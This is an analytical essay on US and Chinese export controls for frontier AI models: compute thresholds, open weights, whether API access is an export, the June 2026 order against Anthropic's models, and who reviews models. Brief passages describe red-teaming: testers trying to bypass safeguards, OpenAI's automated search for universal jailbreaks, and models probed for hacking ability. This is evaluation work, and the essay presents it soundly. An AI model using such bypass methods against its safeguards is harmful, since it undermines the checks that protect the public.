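If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the effective threshold would rise from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁶, and the dense model in the table would no longer need a licence. A developer anywhere in the world could therefore loosen American controls by publishing a strong enough model. If researchers then found a way to match the same open model with half the compute, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10²⁶, because BIS specified that it should not fall as methods improved.

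BIS left the comparison to "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but an average over many skills can hide an unusual strength in one. A closed model might take less compute than the benchmark required and still be much better at hacking than any open model, and the entry would have exempted it. Exporters could rely on guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

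### Open-weight models

The three systems all treat open-weight models more gently than closed ones, in different ways.

ECCN 4E091 did not cover any model with published weights, however powerful. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, since small companies could build on them and independent researchers could study their safety. As a result, a developer would have needed permission or an exception to give its weights to a bank in Paris, but not to publish them online.

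The August framework also excludes open models, according to Axios, and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they are released. However, officials told companies at a meeting on 4 August that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, Mitchell reported. The exclusion is easiest to defend while open models are clearly weaker, because reviewing a closed model protects very little if an open one can do the same things. Whether a government can control published weights at all is a separate question.

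China's draft would not control technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source in future would get an automatic licence and could export under it almost as soon as they had filed. The same treatment would apply to joint research that uses foreign resources and to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. So a Chinese developer would have to tell the government before publishing a listed model, which an American developer did not have to do under ECCN 4E091. Officials could also use the filing process to add conditions later.

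### What moves the line

A threshold written in one year may cover a very different set of models the next.

The simplest reason a compute threshold becomes outdated is that training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the necessary compute in half, a developer could match the dense model in the table with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and fall below the threshold. A fixed threshold, or one that officials can only raise, as in the FRONTIER Act, therefore exempts increasingly capable models. Growing budgets also push ordinary commercial models above the threshold, so it can come to cover too much as well as too little.

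The training total leaves out the computation done when a model is used. A model can work on a problem for longer by writing out intermediate steps, trying several approaches and checking its own results. Using a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For a model with 1 trillion active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Searching for a software flaw for 10 million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many. The extra computation may reveal the flaw, but it adds nothing to the training total. A customer with a large budget can therefore get better results from a model than the developer's tests suggested.

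Distillation lets a small model gain abilities that took a great deal of compute to create. BIS tried to deal with this in the technical notes to ECCN 4E091. By the formula, training a small model with 50 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If more than 10% of that training used unpublished answers from a single model, BIS would also count the operations that produced them. If that model's weights were unpublished too, BIS would add all the compute used to train it. In that case, a small model distilled from the dense model in the table would count as using more than 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and would need a licence.

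However, the 10% rule has a sharp cutoff. In this example, a developer could train on 900 billion tokens of the larger model's answers, or 9% of the total, and count none of the larger model's compute, even though those answers might contain most of what the developer wanted to copy. The rule also depends on developers reporting honestly where their training data came from. BIS claimed authority over foreign-made weights if the data centre that produced them used controlled American chips, but a laboratory that had secretly copied an American model would be unlikely to disclose it.

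Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, can add a dangerous skill with relatively little computation. ECCN 4E091 counted fine-tuning towards the total for closed models. Models built on published weights stayed exempt for up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations, or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The rule's preamble gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, which would have confused anyone working close to the limit. The allowance was more than twice the total training compute of the mixture-of-experts model in the table, so a company could have turned an open model into a specialised hacking tool, kept the new weights private and sent them abroad without a licence.

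A developer can bring a model below the 2-trillion-parameter threshold with only a modest loss of ability, either by removing parameters that contribute little or by training a smaller model on the larger one's answers. BIS closed one version of this loophole for foreign-made models. According to AGORA, weights that fell under ECCN 4E091 stayed under it after fine-tuning or quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware).

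Tools can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. A model that can only write text might describe how to attack a server. If it is connected to software that lets it run programs, read the error messages and try again, it may be able to carry out the attack. Neither a compute test nor a size test would detect this added capability. A capability test would, but only if the examiners used tools as good as the attacker's. China's draft partly addresses this by listing agents separately from models, but a foreign customer with access to the model can often build the agent software itself.

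### Using more than one test

Compute works better for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which ones to restrict. If a compute threshold only triggers an examination, its inaccuracy does less harm, because an unremarkable model that took a lot of compute would not necessarily be restricted. Amodei's proposal and the FRONTIER Act both use compute this way.

The danger is that nobody would examine capable models that fall below the threshold. Lowering it to the 10²⁵ operations that Anthropic suggests would still miss the mixture-of-experts model in the table, which falls just short at 9 × 10²⁴. Adding a size test would catch that model but not a small distilled one. A rule could instead let officials call in any model for testing when they had specific evidence about its abilities, such as a report like Amazon's. This would leave developers somewhat less certain about which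 models will be tested, so the rule would need to require officials to state their evidence, at least to the developer.

The choice of test should also depend on why the government wants to keep a model from foreigners. If the concern is hacking, officials need to know what the model can do against current defences, and its rank doesn't matter. If they want to stop rivals from copying the best American models, rank and training cost are both reasonable guides. A single definition for both purposes would probably restrict some harmless models because they were new and release some dangerous ones because they were old. Last year's model might be good enough for the Paris bank, which only wants to check its payment software, but the model would still need a review if it could break into other banks.

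## What counts as sharing with a foreign entity, and what current law allows

Suppose the Paris bank has an account for a model powerful enough to need a review. A clerk in Paris types a question, computers in Virginia work out the answer, and a few hundred words travel back to France, but the model's weights don't move. If the developer has exported something, BIS can demand a licence for the exchange under existing law. Otherwise, officials need some other legal power or a new statute. No court has decided whether this kind of exchange involves an export.

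### How the regulations define an export

Under BIS's definition, a company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States in any manner. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a deemed export. An item can be a physical good, software or technology, so emailing a model's weights to Paris would be an export. When someone abroad uses a model hosted in the United States, only the model's answers leave the country.

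An AI system's answer is an export only if it counts as an item under export control rules, and the most likely category is technology. The rules use that term for information necessary to develop, produce or use another product. Instructions for building a laser qualify, but a translation of a bank's newsletter does not.

A "release" can be an inspection or a spoken or written exchange. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15* (2016), handing over a password can also require a licence if it opens controlled technology. But the bank's password opens an account with the model, not the weights file.

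BIS rewrote these definitions in 2016. Harvard Law Review quotes the agency's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release, because it reveals nothing. By this logic, someone who reads a model's answers has not received the model, just as a visitor who watches a machine stamp out parts has not received the machine's design.

BIS had already given cloud companies similar advice in three advisory opinions, which the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In 2009 BIS wrote that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create technology and sends the results abroad. In 2011 it concluded that such a company does not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can access customers'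 controlled data. In the 2014 opinion, which is the closest to the bank's case, BIS found no export of software when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it.

Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and all three were still on BIS's website in late June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. But Latham & Watkins cautions that each opinion addresses specific facts, and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. In 2014 BIS was considering ordinary business software rather than software that could write working cyberattacks.

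### The case for treating answers as exports

A user in Paris might ask a model for code that breaks into a power company's control system and receive it. If that code is information necessary to develop or use an item BIS already controls, the model's developer has arguably sent controlled technology to France, even if the weights stay in Virginia. Rozenshtein offers this as a possible basis for the June order. An engineer who emailed the same information abroad might need a licence, and the definition of technology does not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it.

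Frontier models can probably produce information of this kind. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, says this is likely for information covered by the EAR and by the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence technology. But both sets of rules assume a single transfer of fixed information between parties who know each other. A model continually generates new answers for users who may be anonymous, and its developer cannot apply for a licence for an answer before a user has asked the question.

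The argument about answers also supports a much narrower control than the one Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed. Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter named two models but did not mention individual answers or identify any controlled product the answers might help build. A ban on all use also covers answers the models have not yet produced, so it looks like a ban on potential access. Information that is already public also falls outside the rules. If the vulnerabilities Amazon's researchers found were publicly known, as Anthropic says, a list of them was probably not controlled technology, although new code for exploiting them might have been.

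Rozenshtein suggests that officials could justify a ban on all access by arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, so only a complete cutoff would be safe. The legal dispute would then depend on the technical dispute over how much a narrow bypass proves. If the filters stopped nearly every controlled answer, officials would find it hard to justify requiring a licence for the clerk's newsletter.

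Commerce could also argue that access to a model might amount to a slow release of the model itself, because a rival could copy its abilities by collecting enough answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the source code from the object code, but BIS expressly leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation shouldn't make a prompt a release.

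The comparison helps a French student in Ohio more than the Paris bank, because object code is exempt only when a foreigner receives it inside the United States. A company that sends object code to France still exports it. The bank's better defence is that it received no software at all. The distillation argument is also weak for a clerk who asks ten questions a day, but it is stronger for an account that sends millions of prompts in a pattern useful for training. A rule could single out such accounts.

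Mayer Brown says few other companies need to worry if BIS meant only to deal with these two models' offensive abilities. But if BIS now believes it can regulate remote access generally, the firm says, any company selling AI tools over the internet could need licences for foreign customers, and sellers of security software would be the most exposed.

### The provisions Lutnick cited

In the June letter, Lutnick relied on one provision in the regulations and one in the statute. Neither says that using a hosted model is an export.

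The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, deals with foreign military intelligence. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, even one without its own entry on the control list, if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Nearly everything in the United States and nearly everything of American origin abroad is subject to the EAR, so BIS could apply the section to Anthropic's weights even though it was not enforcing ECCN 4E091. But the section covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so officials must first show that the company is making one of these.

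Applying this provision worldwide, as Lutnick did, has some logic because diversion often runs through a third country. For example, a customer in Paris could pass its login to Russian intelligence. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has typically used these letters to restrict dealings with specific parties.

The statutory provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, covers emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce can put interim controls on them, including by informing a company that it needs a licence. This suits a new kind of model better than a rule about spies does. But the section calls for officials to identify the technology first, through an interagency process with public comment. In 2018 BIS asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, and the government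 could argue that this started the process. A court might doubt that a broad notice from 2018 identified two models released in 2026. The section also covers only exports, re-exports and transfers, so it leaves the main question open.

BIS can act quickly and more publicly by using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could do this once it has identified the technical features that concern it. The rule would be clearer because every developer could read the same description, but officials would still have to show that hosted access is an export.

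Anthropic had a possible defence in section 734.7, which excludes published technology and software from the EAR. Harvard Law Review calls this "a plausible out" because anyone could buy access to Fable 5. The defence would have been harder to win than that suggests, because the exclusion is meant for material that people may freely spread further, and subscribers could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy or pass one on. The defence would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. The exclusion fits open-weight models far better.

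### The Legion lawsuit

One American customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington, DC. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order applied directly to them. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

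MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists three statutes that Legion said the order exceeded: ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and to suspend it during the case.

The ECRA claim was probably the most promising, because it raised the question of whether access is an export. The Administrative Procedure Act claim faced a serious obstacle because Congress exempted most decisions under ECRA from that act, including its provisions on court review. A company therefore usually has to argue that officials acted wholly outside their powers or violated the Constitution. Lutnick had not invoked IEEPA, so the IEEPA claim would have mattered mainly if the government had invoked that law as a fallback.

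The government could also have argued that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone. That argument would not have worked for the Canadian developers.

The judge never ruled on these points because Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Few lawsuits could produce a ruling in the 18 days the order lasted. Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a ruling, was negotiating with officials and did not join the suit.

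### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the June order, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would add remote access to the activities BIS can license and punish under ECRA. The June order was based on the assumption that BIS already had this power. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

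The bill would very likely cover the Paris bank, because the model on the server in Virginia is an item and the clerk reaches it over the internet. It would no longer matter whether the answers reveal technology. The definition would also cover a French student in Ohio who uses the same server, because it depends on the user's distance from the machine, not on a border between them.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It had passed an earlier version in September 2024, which stalled in the Senate. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which was still with the Senate Banking Committee in March 2026. On 25 June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to pass the legislation. Like the two emergency-power bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not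 passed it by then.

Mike Lawler, the Republican who introduced the bill, told the House it was needed because "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Senator Dave McCormick, another sponsor, said BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners train AI models on American chips remotely. In January, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports.

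This is good evidence of how Congress and the industry understood the law, but it does not settle what the law means. One chamber's vote in 2026 can't change a statute from 2018, and judges tend to give such votes little weight. Lawmakers also pass bills to remove doubt, and Gabe Amo, a Democrat who spoke for the bill, said only that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. Most of the debate was about Chinese companies renting American chips, although one member, Michael Baumgartner, also mentioned access to tools for offensive cyber operations.

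The Commerce Department's June order treated rented access to Anthropic's models as an export, but lawmakers still described renting as a gap in the controls. Two weeks after the order, on 26 June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes one of them, Josh Gottheimer, warning that adversaries could dodge controls "by simply renting what they can't buy".

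The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS wide discretion. Baumgartner told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text that passed refers to "a foreign person" and lists no countries. BIS would have to write regulations to decide which items and users need a licence. The Secretary would have to inform two congressional committees about the risk and the likely economic effects, but would not need their approval. The law would therefore give an order like the one in June a much stronger legal basis, but developers would still not know when to expect one. The Senate version gives more guidance, since it mentions training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance.

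### Emergency economic powers

The president could try to use IEEPA, the statute behind most American sanctions, to avoid the question of what counts as an export. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the president can restrict dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury's sanctions office already uses this power to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. Selling a foreigner a subscription to a hosted model is a dealing with a foreigner even if it transfers no technology, so IEEPA fits the Paris bank's account better than the EAR does.

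But IEEPA has a limit that the EAR lacks. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to regulate or ban the exchange of "informational materials", such as books, films and news feeds, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the amendment when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials too.

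The Treasury reads the exemption for informational material narrowly, as protecting only material that already exists at the time of the transaction. An American can sell a finished book to someone in a sanctioned country but may need permission to write one to order. A model's answer does not exist until the user asks for it, so on this reading the exemption would not protect it. A weights file already exists, but a court would have to decide whether billions of numbers that nobody can read count as informational material.

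According to Harvard Law Review, IEEPA is an even shakier basis for the June order than the EAR. Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency declaration on information technology, covers foreign products entering the United States, not American products leaving it. The sanctions office also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. The president could declare a new emergency about access to AI models, which would solve the first problem but leave the Berman Amendment in place.

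### Free speech

The First Amendment limits all of these powers, and the closest precedents come from disputes over encryption. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence to publish it. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, without a firm deadline or proper court review. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

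The ruling that survived, from another appeals court in 2000, is narrower. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. But it also accepted that source code makes a computer do things, and that the government may regulate this function if its interest is strong enough. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that debates following the encryption cases established that the government can control intangible code. He is right, but Junger's case means that officials also have to justify the control.

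The free-speech case for weights is weaker than the case for source code, because weights are produced by a training process rather than written by people, and hardly anyone can learn anything by looking at them. Researchers do study and share weights, so the argument isn't hopeless. A model's answers make a stronger case than its weights because they are text that people read, and Americans have a right to receive information as well as to publish it. The Paris bank could probably not rely on the First Amendment, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad have no rights under it. The American developer could still claim its own right to send the answers.

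Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that lawmakers should include First Amendment protections in any licensing system for them without waiting for courts to decide. This is sensible because, if courts decide that weights are speech, a judge could strike down an entire system that lacks those protections, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. If courts decide otherwise, including the protections will have given developers a somewhat fairer process than the Constitution required.

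The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965 in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, it must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. Under export licensing, by contrast, officials can pause the deadline for deciding an application, a company appeals a refusal to the same department that issued it, and the government never needs a judge's permission. A licensing law for weights that followed *Freedman* would need a firm deadline and would require the government to go to court to refuse a license.

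### Citizenship, location and ownership

A rule on sharing with foreigners also has to say who is foreign. Existing regulations use three tests, which often disagree.

Under the deemed-export rule, a person's nationality is their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became French counts as French. Under ITAR, the same engineer counts as both French and Iranian, because the State Department considers every citizenship a person has ever held, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. For organisations, BIS uses the place of incorporation.

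This test works reasonably well for a developer's own staff, whose papers an employer has to check anyway, but badly for a hosted model with hundreds of millions of users.

A location test depends on where the item or the user is. If an American employee carries the weights to London on a laptop, the company has exported them to Britain even if no British person ever sees them. But under a 2016 amendment that Latham & Watkins describe, a company can store properly encrypted technology in most foreign countries without exporting it, until it gives someone there the means to read it. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in London. This exception may not cover running the model there, because the computers have to decrypt the weights to use them.

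A developer that hosts an AI system can estimate a user's location from their IP address. This is much cheaper than checking passports, but a user can rent a connection in another country to appear to be there. A location test also blocks an American working in Paris but allows access to a Russian visiting New York.

An ownership test is based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Suppose a Chinese technology group sets up a subsidiary in Delaware and hires only Americans. The subsidiary is not a foreign person under the EAR, and its office is in the United States, but its owners in China can direct it. Only the ownership test would treat it as Chinese. The test doesn't cover individuals, and companies can try to avoid it by moving their headquarters to Singapore or by using investors who don't count as parents.

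### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

BIS used an ownership test in the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule controls chips and servers, not access to AI models, so the Paris bank can ignore it.

A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to customers headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The same applies if the customers' ultimate parents are headquartered there. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's speed. One of Nvidia's H100 chips scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. If a company links several data centres so that they work as one, it has to count them together, according to Morrison Foerster.

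A data centre needs a licence once it starts serving Chinese customers, even if nobody planned this when the chips arrived. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence. The rule is in force, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January.

BIS restricted remote computing without claiming that it is an export. The licence is for exporting the chips, and whether a company needs one depends on who its remote customers are. BIS's announcement refers to data centres in "third countries", and a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside the rule because nobody has exported anything. This is consistent with the view that BIS needs a physical export before it can act, although it may simply have found chips easier to police than remote use.

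BIS could do something similar for models when their weights are exported. Copying weights to a data centre in London would be an export, so BIS could require a licence whenever the data centre would serve customers with Chinese parent companies. But if a model runs entirely in Virginia, only its answers leave the country, and BIS would again need a new law to require a licence, or a court willing to accept its reading of existing law.

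### Five cases

The table shows whether each test would treat the transfer as foreign, and what the law was in early December 2026. Because ECCN 4E091 is no longer in effect, a developer does not ordinarily need a licence to send weights to France or Britain, even when the transfer is clearly an export. BIS could still require a licence by letter.

| Case | Citizenship or incorporation | Location | Headquarters or ultimate parent | Current law |
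| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Paris bank using an API | Foreign | Foreign: the user is in France | Foreign, but not in a country the November rule targets | Probably not an export, unless an answer contains controlled technology |
| A French engineer at a US laboratory | Foreign, unless a permanent resident or protected refugee | Domestic | Domestic: the employer is American | Opening the weights is probably a deemed export to France |
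| Weights in a US firm's London data centre | Domestic, if only US persons have access | Foreign | Domestic | An export to Britain, unless the weights stay encrypted |
| A British government tester | Foreign | Foreign from London, domestic on a visit to the laboratory | Foreign, but not in a country the November rule targets | Hosted testing is probably not an export; receiving the weights is |
| A US subsidiary of a Chinese parent | Domestic, though its Chinese staff may be foreign persons | Domestic | Foreign, and in a country the November rule targets | No licence for hosted use; the November rule may restrict chips abroad that serve it |

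In the June letter, Lutnick combined the tests of location and citizenship. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by both, the Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary could have kept Fable 5 for its American staff, unless BIS had other grounds to stop it. The French engineer and the UK AI Security Institute would have lost access. The Next Web reported that the institute was evaluating the models when they went offline. If the worry was Chinese military intelligence, the subsidiary deserved a closer look than the engineer or the institute.

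An ownership test would have covered the subsidiary and exempted the engineer, but it would have missed a Chinese intelligence officer with a personal account. A rule could instead require a review only if the user is a citizen of a country of concern or the user's employer has a parent company there. The Paris bank would not need a review under this rule. To apply it, a developer would have to know a lot about its customers, including who owns each company and each individual user's citizenship.

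## Who conducts the review, and by what procedure

A reviewer deciding on the Paris bank's request has to know what the model can do and who the bank is. BIS has vetted foreign customers for decades, and CAISI tests models. But when President Trump set up a review of new models in June 2026, he gave the leading role to the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks.

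### What reviewers can check

Reviewers learn most about a model's abilities when its safeguards are off, because a refusal can hide a skill. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards for this reason, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISI.)

Developers run similar tests themselves. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, OpenAI had it attack Firefox and Chromium, the code Chrome is built on. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

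Reviewers test the safeguards by trying to get past them. OpenAI trained Sol to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers that check its answers as it writes them, and reviews accounts with suspicious patterns. It also used its own models to search for universal bypasses, which took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. A government office with a modest budget could not repeat that search, so it would do better to check OpenAI's results and try attacks the company might not have thought of.

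The security of the weights depends on who stores them. If the bank only has an account, reviewers need to inspect the developer's data centre. If the bank wants its own copy, reviewers need to know who in Paris could open the file and whether an employee could steal it.

Reviewers can also examine the bank itself, including its owners, any intelligence about it and its plans for the model. For a service open to the public, officials can realistically check only how well the developer screens its customers.

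### The candidates compared

| Reviewer | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS, with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State | Customers, uses and destinations | Can use intelligence on the parties | Its parent department also promotes AI exports | An established licensing system, but little experience with AI models |
| NSA | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Very high | Part of the Pentagon, and a likely user of the models | A large agency, but its resources for this task are not public |
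| CAISI | Testing AI models | Can test in classified settings | In the same department as BIS, with no statute to protect it | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, on a small budget |
| Outside evaluators | Testing AI models | Usually little or none | Outside government, but often paid by the developer | Too few for a compulsory system |

The NSA is well placed to judge a model's hacking ability, and it can compare the results with what it knows about foreign spies. But the law firm Ropes & Gray calls it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after the June order the president told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available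 to their own staff. The NSA could therefore be judging a product that it also wants to use, and might prefer that others get it later.

Its director also has broad discretion. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) called this a "dangerous precedent" that would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time.

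Ropes & Gray expects that foreign developers could also face security objections in their own countries if they give a model to an American spy agency for secret tests. A French company like Mistral might reasonably refuse. The problem has not yet come up because officials aimed the review at leading American developers, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

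Outside evaluators can test a model's abilities and safeguards, and may have specialists the government lacks. But they generally cannot see intelligence about a foreign customer, so they could not complete the review of the Paris bank alone. They also have no power to hold a model back unless Congress gives their findings legal weight, as the FRONTIER Act would. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September doesn't give the findings legal weight. Its commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

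### CAISI's agreements and resources

CAISI has the most publicly known experience of testing frontier models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, first made in 2024 and since renegotiated. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

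Within weeks, CAISI's position looked much weaker. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that officials had told CAISI to take down the announcement of the agreements while the White House worked on its executive order. The order did not mention CAISI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented the order. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about these news reports (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). If CAISI stops publishing, the Paris bank cannot read an independent assessment of the model it wants to buy.

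But officials still needed CAISI's testers, who worked on Fable 5's safeguards and GPT-5.6 that summer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the new voluntary standards. The article supports the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI into law and slightly increase its funding. Without such a law, an administration can easily sideline CAISI. Its leadership has also been unstable. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days. Chris Fall replaced him.

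CAISI's operating budget, which the think tank IFP puts at only $15 million, limits how many people it can hire. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. FedScoop also reported that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a hearing in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

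The highest federal salaries are about $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing power. On that budget, CAISI might thoroughly test a few leading models a year, but it could not also investigate thousands of foreign customers.

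### Using the licence process for a model

The ordinary export licence process already brings several departments together to study a customer. They have 30 days to respond, within the 90-day limit described earlier.

Suppose the bank wants its own copy of the weights, and a licence requirement applies. Commerce and State want to approve the export, but Defense fears that thieves could steal the weights from the bank's data centre. The case goes to an interagency committee chaired by a Commerce official, who can approve the licence despite the objection. Defense can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board of senior officials, and finally to the president. The higher committee and the board both decide by majority vote. In practice, Commerce and State might agree to conditions that satisfy Defense, such as storing the weights in a more secure building.

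This process gives each department a say and makes someone responsible for the decision. But it was designed for products whose abilities officials can largely judge from a specification, such as a laser whose power is listed on the application form. Officials can learn what a model does only by testing it. BIS could ask CAISI or the NSA for test results before the 30 days begin, since the departments might otherwise spend most of that time waiting for them.

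BIS can also avoid the process by sending an "is informed" letter, as it did in June.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a different kind of review, which examines the model rather than the customer. He had shelved an earlier draft less than two weeks before. That draft would have given the government access 90 days before release, and the final order cut this to 30 days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

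The review has four steps:

1. Agencies develop the classified hacking tests described earlier and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model meets the threshold, after consulting White House and other officials.
3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders.
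4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, to help secure critical infrastructure.

In the order's text in the Federal Register, the 30 days run up to the date when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. Press accounts often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than 30 days.

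The order contains no final step at which officials approve or refuse a release. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order does not invoke one.

Section 3(c) only prevents officials from using this part of the order as authority for a licence. It doesn't forbid them from using another law, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have. So Commerce did not violate the order's wording when it used export-control law against Anthropic ten days later. The Center for American Progress calls the two actions "a stark contradiction", which is fair as a description of the policy.

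The two procedures also give a developer very different protection:

| | Export licence | Executive Order 14409 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What officials examine | The item, the customer and the use | The model, mainly its hacking ability |
| Who decides | BIS, with Defense, Energy and State | The NSA director decides which models are covered; nobody formally approves a release |
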